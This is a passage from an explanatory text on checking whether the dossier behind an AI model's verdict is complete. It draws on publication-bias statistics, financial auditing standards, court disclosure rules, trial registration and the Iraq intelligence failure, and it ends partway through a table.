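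P-curve assumes that the results are independent and that p-hackers stop soon after they reach 0.05. It can also misclassify a biased study as a true finding. In *p-Curve and p-Hacking in Observational Research*, Bruns and Ioannidis (2016) showed that an unmeasured confounder can produce many low p-values when the treatment does nothing. Simonsohn and his co-authors replied in *P-curve won't do your laundry* that the method still separates findings that would replicate from those that wouldn't. Both claims can be right, because a confounded association will replicate in every new sample with the same confounder.

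P-values from very large studies contain no information about selection, because almost any difference is highly significant and nobody has to manipulate an analysis to reach 0.05. *Publication bias and p-hacking in the effect of COVID-19 on learning* (2026) abandoned a p-curve analysis because some of the studies it reviewed used data from commercial learning platforms with millions of observations.

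Statisticians also disagree about whether the test is sound. Morey and Davis-Stober (2025), in *On the Poor Statistical Properties of the P-Curve Meta-Analytic Procedure*, recommend against using it, partly because a stronger result can weaken the overall verdict. The test leaves out a study with a p-value of 0.054 but includes one with 0.049, which counts against the finding. In the 186 papers they reviewed, 84.4% of p-curves favored a real effect, which could mean that those findings were mostly sound or that the test is easy to pass. Simonsohn (2025), in *P-curve works in practice*, accepts that the test has the properties they describe but argues that these seldom matter. When he made every p-value in simulated sets of about ten studies slightly stronger, the verdict weakened in 0.2% to 2.8% of cases.

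### Modelling the chance of publication

A selection model estimates how likely each kind of result was to be published, then corrects the average effect accordingly. Suppose every study of a treatment had an even chance of a significant result, and every significant result was published. If the journals contain 40 significant and 10 non-significant results, then the studies produced about 40 non-significant results, of which about one in four was published.

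Jack Vevea and Larry Hedges developed a model of this kind in 1995, in which the chance of publication changes in steps at chosen p-values. In John Copas's model, the chance depends on a study's precision and can also be linked to its result. Users can learn little about the strength of that link from published data, so they try a range of values and see how much the estimate changes. Bayesian model averaging fits many models, with and without publication bias, and gives more weight to those that predicted the published results better. The analyst doesn't have to choose one model, but averaging doesn't help much if all of them are wrong.

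All these models must estimate what the results looked like before selection, using only the results that remained after it. They therefore need an assumption about how true effects vary between studies, usually that the effects follow a bell curve. If the real distribution is lopsided, a model may wrongly attribute its shape to selection by editors.

Trinquart and colleagues checked two corrections against the FDA's files. One fitted a line like Egger's and used it to estimate the effect at a standard error of zero, which corresponds to an infinitely large trial. The other was a selection model based on the assumption that less precise trials were less likely to be published.

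| Drug | Published results | Corrected by regression | Corrected by selection model | FDA's files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluoxetine | 0.27 | 0.00 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Escitalopram | 0.36 | 0.17 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Mirtazapine | 0.57 | 0.21 | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| Sertraline | 0.42 | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.25 |
| Average distance from the FDA's figure, all 12 drugs | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.04 | |

The regression's estimates were further from the truth than the uncorrected ones. They were too low for all 12 drugs and showed no effect for fluoxetine, although the journals had published every fluoxetine trial. The earlier example of large and small studies shows how a regression can overcorrect. A line through the two published averages, 0.20 and 0.50, gives an estimate of 0.10 at a standard error of zero, and the true effect is twice that.

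The selection model did much better, partly because the researchers supplied their own estimates of the chance of publication, about 80% for the most precise trials and 40% for the least precise. The model multiplied each effect by that chance, which reduced the 12 estimates by 13% to 26%. The correct reduction for all the drugs together was 24%, from 0.41 to 0.31. Other starting values could have given a worse answer, and an auditor without the FDA's files would not have known which to use.

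#### Selection that no test can find

A larger dossier does not always solve the problem. Faridani (2025), in *When is p-hacking detectable?*, proves that some selection leaves the reported results looking exactly like honest ones. He works with t-statistics, which are estimates divided by their standard errors. Suppose that the true effects in a field follow a bell curve around zero, with a standard deviation of 1 on this scale. Each researcher runs two analyses with independent errors and reports the larger result. A reported t-statistic is then

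true effect + the larger of two random errors.

Both errors follow the same bell curve as the true effects. The reported statistics would have exactly the same distribution in an honest field where each researcher runs one analysis and the true effect is itself the larger of two draws from that curve. The average true effect is 0.56 in the honest field and zero in the other, but nobody who has only the reported statistics can tell which field they came from.

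Other habits leave a trace. If researchers run the second analysis only when the first falls short of significance, the number of results jumps at the threshold. Faridani designed a test that would catch every detectable kind of selection, given enough data. He applied it to 19,155 t-statistics from leading economics journals and found distortions in all four research designs he examined. He found none in 17,680 t-statistics from large medical trials, but that result is compatible with both honest reporting and undetectable selection.

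### Rosenthal's fail-safe N

In 1979 the psychologist Robert Rosenthal proposed the *fail-safe N*, the number of hidden studies that would make a combined result lose its significance. Calculating it requires no plot or model. It uses Z-scores, which measure each result in standard errors above or below zero. The combined score for k studies is the sum of their Z-scores divided by √k, and it must reach 1.645 to be significant at the one-sided 5% level.

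Suppose that a dossier contains ten studies, each with Z = 2. The combined score is 20/√10, or 6.3. If N hidden studies have Z-scores that average zero, they add nothing to the total but increase the number of studies, so the score becomes

20 / √(10 + N).

This falls below 1.645 when N reaches 138. Rosenthal suggested that a finding was safe if N was larger than 5k + 10, which is 60 here, so the ten studies pass easily.

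The answer depends heavily on the assumption that the hidden studies average zero. If they average −1, the score becomes (20 − N) / √(10 + N), and 13 hidden studies are enough.

| Average Z of the hidden studies | Hidden studies needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 138 |
| −0.11 | 59 |
| −0.5 | 22 |
| −1 | 13 |

The fail-safe N assumes that unpublished studies have an average Z-score of zero, which is an odd choice when someone has selected the evidence. If a treatment has no effect, the Z-scores of all studies, published and unpublished, average zero. But if journals publish only the top 5%, the rest average −0.11. Using −0.11 instead of zero more than halves the fail-safe N and takes it below Rosenthal's own limit. If an evaluator who wants approval hides the worst results first, the hidden results will average even lower.

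The measure fell out of favor for other reasons too. It considers only significance, not the size of the effect. If the hidden studies are as large as the published ones and average zero, ten of them would halve the average effect in this example, yet the combined score would still be 4.5, well above the threshold for significance. A large fail-safe N is also reassuring only if false positives are rare. At the 5% level, a researcher would need about 180 studies of a non-existent effect to get nine significant results. *What a Decade of P-Curve Tells Us About False-Positive Psychology* puts the number at 18 if the researcher p-hacks. Simonsohn and colleagues point out that such a researcher may have many unpublished failed analyses but few unpublished failed studies.

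An auditor can still ask how many omitted studies it would take to reverse a conclusion, provided they report the answer under a range of assumptions about what those studies found, as with the other tipping points in the previous section.

### Signs of omission in a dossier

A model that receives 30 trial results with their standard errors can run most of these tests in a few lines of code. The ten pass-or-fail reports in the running example have neither standard errors nor p-values, so there is nothing to plot. Most dossiers of letters, inspection notes and reports also lack these numbers, so an auditor has to look for other signs that evidence is missing.

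One sign of selection is that the results agree too often. The published antidepressant trials had a median of 153 patients. Even if the true effect size were 0.41, the estimate from the journal articles, a trial of that size with two equal groups would give a significant result only about 72% of the time. At that rate, about 37 of the 51 published trials would be positive, but the journals contained 48 positive trials. The calculation is rough because the trials differed in size and some compared several doses. But it uses only published figures and detects a problem that the funnel plots missed.

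To use this sign, the auditor has to know how much disagreement to expect. If a sound system passes each test with probability 0.9, it will pass ten in a row 35% of the time, so ten straight passes are no cause for suspicion. It will pass forty in a row only 1.5% of the time. An evaluator who knows this can include a token failure to avoid suspicion, and the running example's nine passes and one failure look natural.

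Documents may also mention items that the dossier doesn't contain. A 2022 study by Turner and colleagues found that one review article cited a missing trial of the antidepressant desvenlafaxine as "an unpublished report with the code name Des 223", while another, by employees of the manufacturer, called it "data on file". Both phrases show that someone ran the trial, though they don't reveal its result.

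Fox and colleagues' method checks listed items one at a time, so it needs a list. A model can build a partial list from references like these by extracting every report, appendix, meeting and test that the documents mention, and then look for each one. The list will not include anything the evaluator kept out of all the documents.

Gaps in dates and numbering are weaker evidence of selection. If a laboratory's reports run from 1 to 12 and the dossier lacks 7 and 9, the auditor should ask for them, but they may be missing for an innocent reason. The FDA's files contain nine relevant trials of desvenlafaxine, numbered 223, 304, 306, 308, 309, 317, 320, 332 and 333. A reader who assumed that every missing number was a hidden trial would have suspected dozens that were not among the relevant trials. A one-quarter gap in monthly inspection reports is more suspicious, because three reports were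 due in that time.

Omissions within a document can be harder to find than missing documents. An auditor can check whether an article reports results for every measurement described in its methods. But in the 11 antidepressant articles that presented other trials as positive, the methods also appeared to differ from those the companies had given the FDA, so this check could have found nothing missing. *The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases on the apparent efficacy* examined 105 antidepressant trials, including the original 74, and found ten negative trials that had been published as positive. It concluded that nobody could have identified them without the FDA's reviews.

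An auditor can test whether a model uses such signs by giving it simulated trials, which it cannot recognise from its training. In some runs the model receives the complete results, and in others the auditor first removes most of the unfavourable ones. In every run, the auditor asks how likely it is that results are missing. If the model gives the same answer for both sets, it is not using the signs, and a high estimate for both reflects only general caution.

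## Checking that the inputs are complete

Results that agree too often, or a missing number in a series, can make an auditor suspect that a dossier is incomplete, but a dossier with neither sign may still be incomplete. Suppose one manufacturer runs ten tests, gets nine passes and one failure, and submits every report. Another runs twenty tests and submits only nine passes and one failure. The two dossiers can match word for word, in which case no check that uses only the dossier can show which one is complete. A covering letter with the statement "these are all our tests" doesn't help, because the second manufacturer can enclose the same letter.

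To check that the inputs are complete, the auditor needs a source that the evaluator does not control. Turner and colleagues used the FDA's files for the antidepressant trials. For a machine, the source might be the testing laboratory's invoices or a regulator's record of accidents. Accountants, courts and medical researchers have developed ways to use such sources.

### Vouching and tracing

Financial auditors compare a company's accounts with the documents behind them, and the errors they can find depend on where they start. In *vouching*, the auditor picks an entry in the accounts and looks for the document that supports it. This exposes false entries, such as a recorded sale for which no goods left the warehouse. In *tracing*, the auditor picks a document, such as a shipping note, and looks for the matching entry in the accounts. This exposes omissions, such as a shipment that was never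 recorded as a sale.

An auditor could check every entry in a company's accounts, find them all genuine, and still miss a sale that nobody recorded. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets standards for audits of public companies in the United States. Its sampling standard, *AS 2315*, requires an auditor looking for omitted items to sample from a source that includes them. For example, to find purchases missing from a company's list of debts, the auditor might sample the payments the company made later.

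To vouch a model's dossier, the auditor would ask the laboratory named on each report whether the report is genuine. All ten reports in the running example would pass. To trace, the auditor would start from the laboratory's invoices and look for the matching reports in the dossier. If there are 20 invoices, one for each test, and the auditor picks three at random, the chance that all three match reports in the dossier is 120/1,140, or about 11%, so the auditor has about an 89% chance of discovering that reports are missing. The invoices wouldn't show whether the product passed those tests.

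An evaluator who wants approval has a reason to invent favorable items and leave out unfavorable ones. The auditor should therefore concentrate on checking reported passes against the original records (vouching) and checking that failures in those records appear among the inputs (tracing).

### What the auditing standards require

Many countries base their audit rules on the International Standards on Auditing, which the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) publishes. Its standard on evidence is ISA 500, and the American equivalent is the PCAOB's *AS 1105*. Both address the problem that much of an auditor's evidence comes from the company under audit.

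Paragraph 9 of ISA 500, whose wording TaxGuru reproduces, requires the auditor to evaluate whether information produced by the company is reliable enough, which includes obtaining evidence, where necessary, that it is accurate and complete. AS 1105 requires the auditor to test either the information's accuracy and completeness or the company's controls over them. A control is a routine safeguard, such as software that numbers every test report and prevents anyone from deleting one.

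The current ISA 500 dates from a project that ended in 2008, with amendments from 2018. IAASB (2026) published a draft replacement for consultation in August, and its *Summary Work Plan for 2024-2027* (2026) sets the end of 2027 as the target for the final text. AS 1105 changed more recently. For audits of financial years that begin on or after 15 December 2025, a new paragraph covers electronic information that a company received from someone else and passed to the auditor (PCAOB, 2025). The auditor must understand where the information came from and what the company did with it, and then test either whether the company altered it or the controls that should prevent alteration. The same check would suit a laboratory report that the manufacturer converted to plain text before giving it to a model.

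Asking the company whether it has handed over everything is not enough, because under AS 1105 questions to a company's staff cannot by themselves provide sufficient evidence. A confirmation is stronger because an outside party writes directly to the auditor, but the auditor still has to ask the right question. Asking a laboratory to list every test it ran for the manufacturer since January can reveal omissions, whereas asking "Did you run these ten tests?" can only confirm the tests in the dossier. The PCAOB similarly warns that confirming the debts a company has recorded its customers as owing cannot be relied on to reveal unrecorded ones. Even a full list from one laboratory will not include tests that the manufacturer ran elsewhere.

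AS 1105 also allows an auditor to choose the largest or most suspicious transactions to examine, but the auditor must not project the results to the others. The same limit applies to a dossier when an evaluator with a stake in the outcome chose its contents.

The closest parallel to a model's verdict may be the work of a company's specialist, such as an engineer hired to estimate repair costs. The PCAOB requires the auditor to test the accuracy and completeness of the company data the specialist used, and to examine the specialist's methods and assumptions. The more the company can influence the specialist's judgment, the more persuasive the auditor's evidence has to be. The PCAOB defines a specialist as a person or firm, so these rules don't cover an AI model directly. But a model usually can't visit the site, and it depends on what the company supplies at least as much as an engineer does.

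### How many items to draw

Once the auditor knows that ten reports are missing, the auditor should choose some of them at random and read them. If the evaluator chose them, the evaluator could withhold the failures again. Australia's Auditing and Assurance Standards Board requires that every unit in the population have a chance of selection.

Suppose that four of the ten unseen reports are failures, the smallest number that makes the claim of an 80% pass rate false. If the auditor draws three reports, the chance that none is a failure is

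6/10 × 5/9 × 4/8 = 1/6,

so the chance of exposing at least one is 5/6, or 83%.

| Reports drawn | 4 failures among the ten | 3 failures | 1 failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 30% | 10% |
| 3 | 83% | 71% | 30% |
| 5 | 98% | 92% | 50% |
| 7 | 100% | 99% | 70% |

Finding one failure does not settle whether the claim is true. The claim still holds if there are three unseen failures, and in that case a draw of three reports would include at least one failure 71% of the time. To be certain, the auditor has to keep drawing until finding either four failures, which refute the claim, or seven passes, which establish it.

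If a share p of the items in a large pool is adverse, the chance that n random draws miss all of them is about (1 − p)ⁿ. When 5% of the items are adverse, it takes 59 draws to bring that chance below 5% (0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.048).

| Adverse share of the pool | Draws for a 95% chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|
| 20% | 14 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

Once the pool is large, its size hardly affects how many documents an auditor needs to draw. The auditor needs 59 draws whether the pool has 10,000 documents or a million, and 51 if it has only 200. If all of them are clean, the auditor has good evidence that less than 5% of the pool is adverse. For comparison, the PCAOB's sampling standard gives 5% or less as a reasonable limit on the failure rate of a company's controls when the auditor wants a high degree of assurance from the sample.

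A random sample is likely to miss a single decisive document. If one of 1,000 reports describes a brake failure that injured someone, a sample of 59 has a 5.9% chance of including it. The PCAOB tells auditors to examine an item individually if they cannot justify the risk of leaving it to a sample. In an audit of an AI system, that could mean reading every injury report and sampling the rest.

Sometimes the evaluator cannot produce a report that the auditor has selected. If the evaluator could substitute another report, it would never have to show a failure. Under AS 2315, the auditor supposes that the missing item is bad. If that would change the conclusion, the auditor has to look for other evidence; otherwise, there is no need to find the item. The auditor also has to consider why the item is missing and whether the reason casts doubt on the honesty of the company's managers.

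### Disclosure in court

Courts face the same problem when one side holds most of the evidence. The best-known American rule comes from *Brady v. Maryland* (1963). John Brady admitted taking part in a robbery that ended in murder but said his companion, Charles Boblit, had done the killing. His lawyer asked to see Boblit's statements. The prosecution showed him several but withheld one in which Boblit admitted to the killing. The Supreme Court held that withholding evidence favorable to the accused violates due process if the evidence is material to guilt or punishment, whether or not the prosecutor acted in bad faith. Brady's conviction stood, but he received a new hearing on his punishment.

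In later cases, the Court defined evidence as material if there is a reasonable probability that disclosing it would have changed the result. Judges have to consider all the withheld items together, for much the same reason that an auditor should remove inputs in groups as well as one at a time. Prosecutors also have to find out what the police know, so they cannot avoid the duty to disclose by not asking.

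The duty to disclose evidence has a weakness because the prosecutor decides what to hand over and the defence may never learn of a mistake. An auditor who asks an evaluator for "anything important that counts against the product" relies on the evaluator's judgment in the same way. It is safer to ask for a category that leaves less room for judgment, such as every test report with a recorded failure.

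Under the *rule of completeness* (Federal Rule of Evidence 106), if one party introduces part of a statement, the other can require the introduction of any other part, or any other statement, that in fairness the court should consider at the same time. Likewise, if a dossier contains only page 3 of an inspection report, the auditor should ask for the whole report. The rule is of little use to a party who doesn't know what else exists.

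When evidence has disappeared, a court may draw an *adverse inference* against the party that lost it. In the English case *Armory v. Delamirie* (1722), a chimney sweep's boy found a jewel and took it to a goldsmith's shop, where an apprentice removed the stones. The goldsmith did not produce them, so the judge told the jury to value them as stones of the finest quality. The unravelling argument relies on the same assumption, that whatever a party fails to disclose is unfavourable to it.

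American courts are now more cautious about lost electronic records. Under a 2015 amendment to Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 37(e), a judge may tell jurors to presume that lost information was unfavorable only after finding that the party intended to deprive the other side of it. If the loss was merely careless but caused harm, the judge can order milder remedies. An auditor can treat a lost report as a possible failure without proving intent, because the purpose is to estimate the pass rate, not to punish anyone. But the reason for the loss affects how likely a failure is, so a report lost in an office fire is less suspicious than one that someone deleted after reading the result.

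#### Expert opinion and proposed Rule 707

Federal Rule of Evidence 702 requires an expert's opinion to rest on "sufficient facts or data". An expert could meet this standard even if someone withheld other facts, since the test is whether the facts the expert had support the opinion. The opposing lawyer can ask during cross-examination what the expert was not shown.

A party might avoid Rule 702 by presenting an AI system's output without an expert. Proposed Rule 707 would close this gap by applying similar standards to the output itself. According to *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026), the committee, which advises the federal judiciary, published a draft in August 2025. Some commentators thought the rule premature, while others, including the American Civil Liberties Union, replied that parties were already presenting AI evidence without experts, especially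 in criminal cases. In May 2026 the committee revised the draft but decided not to recommend the revised version or publish it for further comment.

The revised draft would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the system reliably produced its output, and it repeats the requirement of sufficient facts or data. A proposed note would have judges consider whether the inputs are sufficient for a valid output, what records the system keeps and deletes, and whether anyone can reproduce or audit the result. The note's example of an insufficient input is unrepresentative training data. A judge could also apply the note's wording to a one-sided dossier, but the note would not require a party to list the documents it left out.

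Proposed Rule 707 may never take effect. At a meeting on 15 October 2026, expert panelists struggled to define "AI-generated" evidence, according to Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026). In early November, Overley's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* (2026) reported that officials were moving towards shelving the judiciary's work on AI rules. Even before those reports, Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) said the rule was more than three years from taking effect at the earliest. Rule 702 still applies when an expert witness uses AI to reach an opinion.

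Ontario's Civil Rules Committee has proposed a different approach, under which parties would disclose the AI system they used, its training methods and their prompts, according to Legal 500's *New Civil Procedure Rules For AI-Generated Evidence Arriving Soon* (2026). If the prompt contained the dossier, the other side could see what the model received and argue about what was missing.

### Lists made before the results

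Disclosure after the fact depends on someone remembering, finding and admitting to the unfavorable items. Medical researchers have tried to avoid this through *trial registration*, in which they enter a trial's design and the main outcome it will measure in a public database such as ClinicalTrials.gov before anyone knows the results. In 2005 a group of leading medical journals began to refuse new trials that had not been registered before enrolling their first patient. If a registered trial never appears in a journal, readers can see that it existed and ask what happened to it.

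*Preregistration* also fixes the analysis in advance. Researchers deposit a dated plan stating their hypothesis, what they will measure and how they will analyse it, and readers can compare this plan with the published article. Without it, readers could not easily tell that the main outcome had changed, as it had in several of the antidepressant articles.

A list of tests has some value even if the evaluator keeps the results secret, because readers need to know how many tests there were to judge how much evidence hand-picked passes provide.

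Registration can still fail if someone runs a trial without registering it, or registers it after seeing the results. A company could also register 40 small trials and submit the best ten. A vague plan lets researchers choose an analysis later. The auditor therefore has to check the registrations' dates and level of detail, and count how many never led to a report.

### An index-and-draw procedure for a model's dossier

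These methods can be combined into a procedure for auditing a model's conclusion. It has five steps.

1. **Fix an index of the pool.** Before the tests begin, the evaluator lists every planned test with a number, a date and the name of whoever will run it, and gives a copy to the auditor. If the documents already exist, the evaluator defines the pool by a rule, such as "all inspection reports on this machine since 2023", and lists everything that fits. The auditor should hold the list before choosing what to draw.
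2. **Record searches and exclusions.** The evaluator notes where they looked, what they searched for, how many items they found and why they left any out.
3. **Test the index.** The auditor traces items from invoices, laboratory bookings or accident records to the index, and asks outside parties to list what they hold.
4. **Draw items at random.** The auditor selects from the indexed items that are not in the dossier. If the evaluator can't produce one, the auditor provisionally counts it as unfavorable.
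5. **Run the model again.** The auditor gives the model the enlarged dossier and compares the new verdict with the old one.

In the second step, the auditor can check that the included and excluded documents add up to the total found. Suppose the evaluator's searches found 64 documents, of which 30 were excluded as duplicates, 14 because they concerned another product and 10 as "unrepresentative", while the other 10 went into the dossier. These numbers add up, but someone could label a document "unrepresentative" after seeing an unwelcome result. The auditor can remove the results from the ten "unrepresentative" documents and ask a second person to apply the same exclusion rule. If that person would have kept most of them, the original exclusions probably depended on the results.

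The third step is necessary because a random draw from an incomplete index has the same weakness as a sample of recorded sales. If a manufacturer left its ten worst tests off the index, the auditor would not find them no matter how many of the others they drew.

The last step needs some care, because combining hand-picked and random reports can mislead the model. In the running example, the dossier contains nine passes and one failure. Suppose the auditor draws three of the ten unseen reports and gets two passes and a failure. A model that simply counts will find 11 passes out of 13, or 85%, and answer yes again. But the three drawn reports have to stand for all ten unseen ones. Projecting their pass rate gives

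9 + (10 × 2/3) ≈ 15.7 passes out of 20,

or 78%, which is just below the required 80%. The auditor should therefore tell the model which reports were drawn at random and how many others they represent. Three reports are too few for a firm answer here, so the auditor would need to draw more.

As in the earlier tests, each run needs a new conversation, and there must be enough runs to rule out chance. If the verdict doesn't change, the model may be right, or its tipping point may be too high. Comparing its answer with a calculation like the one above helps to distinguish these two cases.

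An auditor who adds only failures creates another one-sided set of documents. In its revised standard on fraud, IAASB (2025) added a requirement that auditors design their procedures without favouring either evidence that supports management or evidence that contradicts it. Drawing documents at random meets this requirement better than searching for the worst ones. An auditor who also searches for serious incidents should give those to the model separately, with a description of how they were found.

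### Confidentiality

An evaluator may object that the withheld documents contain patient records or trade secrets. National Law Review's *Ai Forensic Tools* (2026), for example, reports that companies selling forensic AI tools are reluctant to reveal their methods. This is a reasonable objection to publishing the pool, but the auditor doesn't need to publish it and can carry out most of the procedure without reading it.

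In American civil courts, a party that withholds a document because of legal privilege must describe it well enough for the other side to assess the claim, without revealing the privileged contents. Lawyers usually do this in a list called a privilege log, and a judge can read a disputed document in private. An evaluator could similarly list each confidential test by number, date and laboratory, and let the auditor read a sample of the reports on the evaluator's premises. The model can also run there, so that only its verdict leaves the building. Outside reviewers of AI developers face a similar access problem.

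The evaluator can also supply a *cryptographic hash* of each file when the index is made. A hash is a short code calculated from a file's contents, and in practice nobody can alter the file without changing the code. The auditor can keep the hashes without seeing the files, and later use them to check that a drawn report is the original. The evaluator then can't rewrite a report after the draw without being detected, but can still leave a report off the index.

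If some reports must stay closed even to the auditor, the auditor can use worst-case bounds to see how much those reports could change the pass rate. The auditor should also check whether confidentiality is related to the results. For example, injury reports contain medical details, so a rule that removes every document with medical details will remove many of the most serious failures and leave the routine passes in.

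### Cost

Checking that the inputs are complete costs money, and someone has to decide how much checking is worthwhile. The PCAOB accepts some uncertainty in an audit, weighing the cost of examining everything against the harm a wrong conclusion could do. The committee that drafted Rule 707 also heard objections about cost, in that case the expense of expert testimony. National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* reports a concern that wealthy parties could afford experts and others could not.

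A few draws can reduce the risk considerably. In an earlier example, one kind of product had a 20% chance of failing each test, and the evaluator would have submitted nine passes and one failure whenever the pool allowed it. The claim had a 37% risk of being false, too high for an auditor who would accept at most 20%.

| Unseen reports drawn, all of them passes | Risk that the claim is false |
|---|---|
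| 0 | 37% |
| 1 | 28% |
| 2 | 19% |
| 3 | 11% |

Two passing draws are enough to bring the risk below the auditor's limit, but if one of the first three draws fails, the risk is still about 38%. The auditor should set a maximum number of draws beforehand, because stopping as soon as the result looks good is also selecting evidence.

Models have made it cheaper to read documents, which weakens the case for sampling. AS 1105 lists automation as one reason to test every item instead of a sample. If the evaluator already has 500 inspection reports in electronic form, a model can probably read them all for less than an expert would charge to discuss ten. It is harder to find out whether there were 500 reports or 600, because the evaluator still has to ask the laboratories, check their invoices and wait for replies.

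## Probing the assumptions behind a conclusion

An auditor who has read all 20 reports in the running example can count the passes. An auditor who has read only some of them relies, as the model does, on unchecked premises. An *assumption* is a premise that the conclusion needs and the dossier does not establish. The model saw nine passes and one failure and concluded that at least 80% of the 20 tests passed. That conclusion requires at least seven passes among the ten unseen reports. The usual reason for expecting so many is that the unseen reports resemble the seen ones, but the dossier does not establish that resemblance.

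The dossier leaves many other things open, such as who typed the reports, but these are not assumptions because the conclusion doesn't depend on them.

### Listing assumptions and denying them

A verdict seldom states all its assumptions, but an auditor can list them by writing the verdict out as an argument and looking for missing steps. For example, concluding from "nine of these ten are passes" that "at least 16 of all 20 are passes" requires a premise about the other ten. The auditor can also ask the model what must be true for its verdict to be right, have it quote the passage that establishes each premise, and add any premise without a passage to the list. The auditor may find more assumptions by telling another model that the verdict turned out to be wrong, even though every document was genuine, and asking how that could have happened.

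In the running example, the list might be:

- The unseen reports resemble the seen ones.
- The pool contains 20 reports, as the evaluator stated.
- All ten reports concern the current version of the product.
- The laboratories used the same standard for a pass.

When a model is asked for its assumptions, it answers a new question, and its list may not match what led to its conclusion. In Naphade's experiment, Llama usually failed to name the document that mattered most to its own answer. The auditor should therefore test each assumption by adding a sentence that contradicts it, asking the original question again in a new conversation, and comparing the answers over many runs.

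| Sentence added to the dossier | Correct answer to "Are at least 80% passes?" |
|---|---|
| "The evaluator did not choose the reports at random." | Cannot tell (between 45% and 95%) |
| "The evaluator included as many passes as the pool allowed." | No (9 of 20, or 45%) |
| "Six of the ten unseen reports are passes." | No (15 of 20, or 75%) |
| "The pool contains 11 reports, not 20." | Yes (at least 9 of 11, or 82%) |
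| "Three of the passes concern an old version and do not count." | Cannot tell (eight of the ten unseen reports must now be passes) |
| "The laboratories printed the reports in color." | Same as before |

In the second row, the evaluator would have shown a tenth pass if there had been one, so all ten unseen reports are failures. The last row is a control. If it changes the model's answer, the model is reacting to the extra text, which makes the other rows hard to interpret.

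A denial has to be specific. A vague one, such as "The unseen reports may be different", is compatible with an answer of yes, so a model that keeps that answer has not necessarily made a mistake. But if the model still answers yes after reading that only six of the unseen reports are passes, it is ignoring the premise or miscounting. As with deletions, the auditor should also deny some premises in pairs, because either one alone may be enough to support the verdict.

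If denying a premise changes the answer, the conclusion depends on that premise, but the auditor still needs outside evidence, such as a random sample of the unseen reports, to find out whether the premise is true. The auditor can use denial tests to decide where to spend money on such evidence, because a premise doesn't need investigating if the correct answer is the same with and without it.

An auditor can also test how the model would have treated a report if its result had been the opposite. Dhami, Belton and Mandel discuss using this technique with people in *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis* (2019). They cite a 1984 experiment by Lord, Lepper and Preston, in which people who imagined their response to the opposite evidence became less inclined to discount evidence that conflicted with their views. If a model dismisses a reported failure because the laboratory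 was small, the auditor can change the failure to a pass and check whether the model still discounts the report for that reason.

### Iraq's weapons and the key assumptions check

Intelligence analysts often work from selected evidence, because foreign governments try to control what outsiders see. The CIA's *A Tradecraft Primer* (2009) describes 12 techniques for challenging analysts' judgments. One is the *key assumptions check*, in which analysts write down their current conclusion, list every stated and unstated premise behind it, and ask why each must be true and when it might fail. They then keep only the premises the conclusion needs and consider what information would undermine them.

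The American assessments of Iraq before the 2003 invasion show what can happen when analysts don't probe their assumptions. In October 2002 a National Intelligence Estimate, a joint assessment by US intelligence agencies, judged that Iraq was rebuilding its weapons programs and had up to 500 metric tons of chemical weapons. Investigators later found that Iraq had destroyed its stockpiles after the 1991 Gulf War. The WMD Commission's *Report to the President of the United States* (2005) found no sign that the agencies had distorted the evidence, and the analysts believed what they wrote.

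The analysts had started from a reasonable premise. Iraq had made and used chemical weapons, had hidden its nuclear program, and had failed to account for stocks it once declared. According to the commission, analysts came to hold this premise so firmly that they required proof that Iraq did *not* have such weapons. The CIA's nuclear analysts said they would have needed specific information from a very well-placed source to conclude that Iraq was not rebuilding its nuclear program.

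Some of the assumptions would have been easy to check. The CIA thought the aluminum tubes Iraq was buying were for enriching uranium, partly because the U.S. government's rocket specialists considered them too precisely made for rockets. But those specialists did not know what precision Iraq's own rockets, or comparable American ones, required.

Analysts also assumed that Iraqi ammunition depots were being photographed as often as before. They saw more activity in satellite images of the depots in 2002 and concluded that Iraq was moving chemical weapons. They did not know that the United States had more than doubled its imagery collection on Iraqi weapons targets between 2001 and 2002, and had begun to photograph depots it had not covered regularly before. Much of the apparent increase in activity may have come from the increase in pictures. An analyst who had written the assumption down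 could have asked the agency that took the pictures whether it was true.

The commission uses the term "layering" for building one judgment on another without carrying the uncertainty forward. The estimate stated that Iraq had added much of its chemical stockpile in the previous year. This claim rested largely on the depot images, and therefore on the assumption that the activity in them involved chemical weapons. A later review of the images rejected that assumption. A senior analyst also told the commission that he and his colleagues had been moving towards the view that Iraq had little chemical weapons activity, until a report of biological weapons reversed that shift. The report came from a single source, code-named Curveball.

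A conclusion that rests on several uncertain premises can look stronger than it is. If it needs three independent premises and each is 80% likely, the chance that all three are true is 0.8³, or about 51%. A reader who treats each premise as settled once it seems likely will overlook the 49% chance that at least one is false. An AI system can make the same mistake when it summarises documents and then judges from its own summary, because the summary may leave out qualifiers such as "probably".

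Britain's Iraq Inquiry (2016) examined the same failure in London. Its chairman, John Chilcot, criticized intelligence chiefs for not considering that Iraq might no longer have the weapons, as MPR News' *Iraq inquiry chief* (2016) reported. A list of assumptions would have helped only if it included that possibility.

### Competing hypotheses

Richards Heuer, who worked for the CIA, designed a method that makes analysts write down the alternatives first. He describes it in *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, a chapter of a 1999 book. Analysts usually pick the answer that seems likeliest and look for support, he argues, and they find plenty because most evidence fits several answers. His method has eight steps:

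1. List the possible hypotheses, preferably with colleagues who have different backgrounds.
2. List the evidence and arguments for and against each one, including assumptions and anything that should be visible but isn't.
3. Draw a matrix with the hypotheses across the top and the evidence down the side. Compare each item with every hypothesis before moving to the next item.
4. Remove items that fit all the hypotheses equally well, and reword the hypotheses if necessary.
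5. Try to reject hypotheses. The one with the least evidence against it is probably the most likely.
6. Check whether the conclusion depends on a few items that could be wrong or misleading.
7. Report how likely every hypothesis is.
8. Name future events that would suggest the conclusion is wrong.

An auditor could draw the matrix below for the running example. The matrix adds two facts to the example: the evaluator's covering letter calls the ten reports typical, and all ten come from the manufacturer's own laboratory, although outside laboratories ran some of the tests. "Claim" means the claim that at least 80% of the 20 tests were passes.

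| Evidence | Claim true, random draw | Claim false, random draw | Claim true, chosen reports | Claim false, chosen reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
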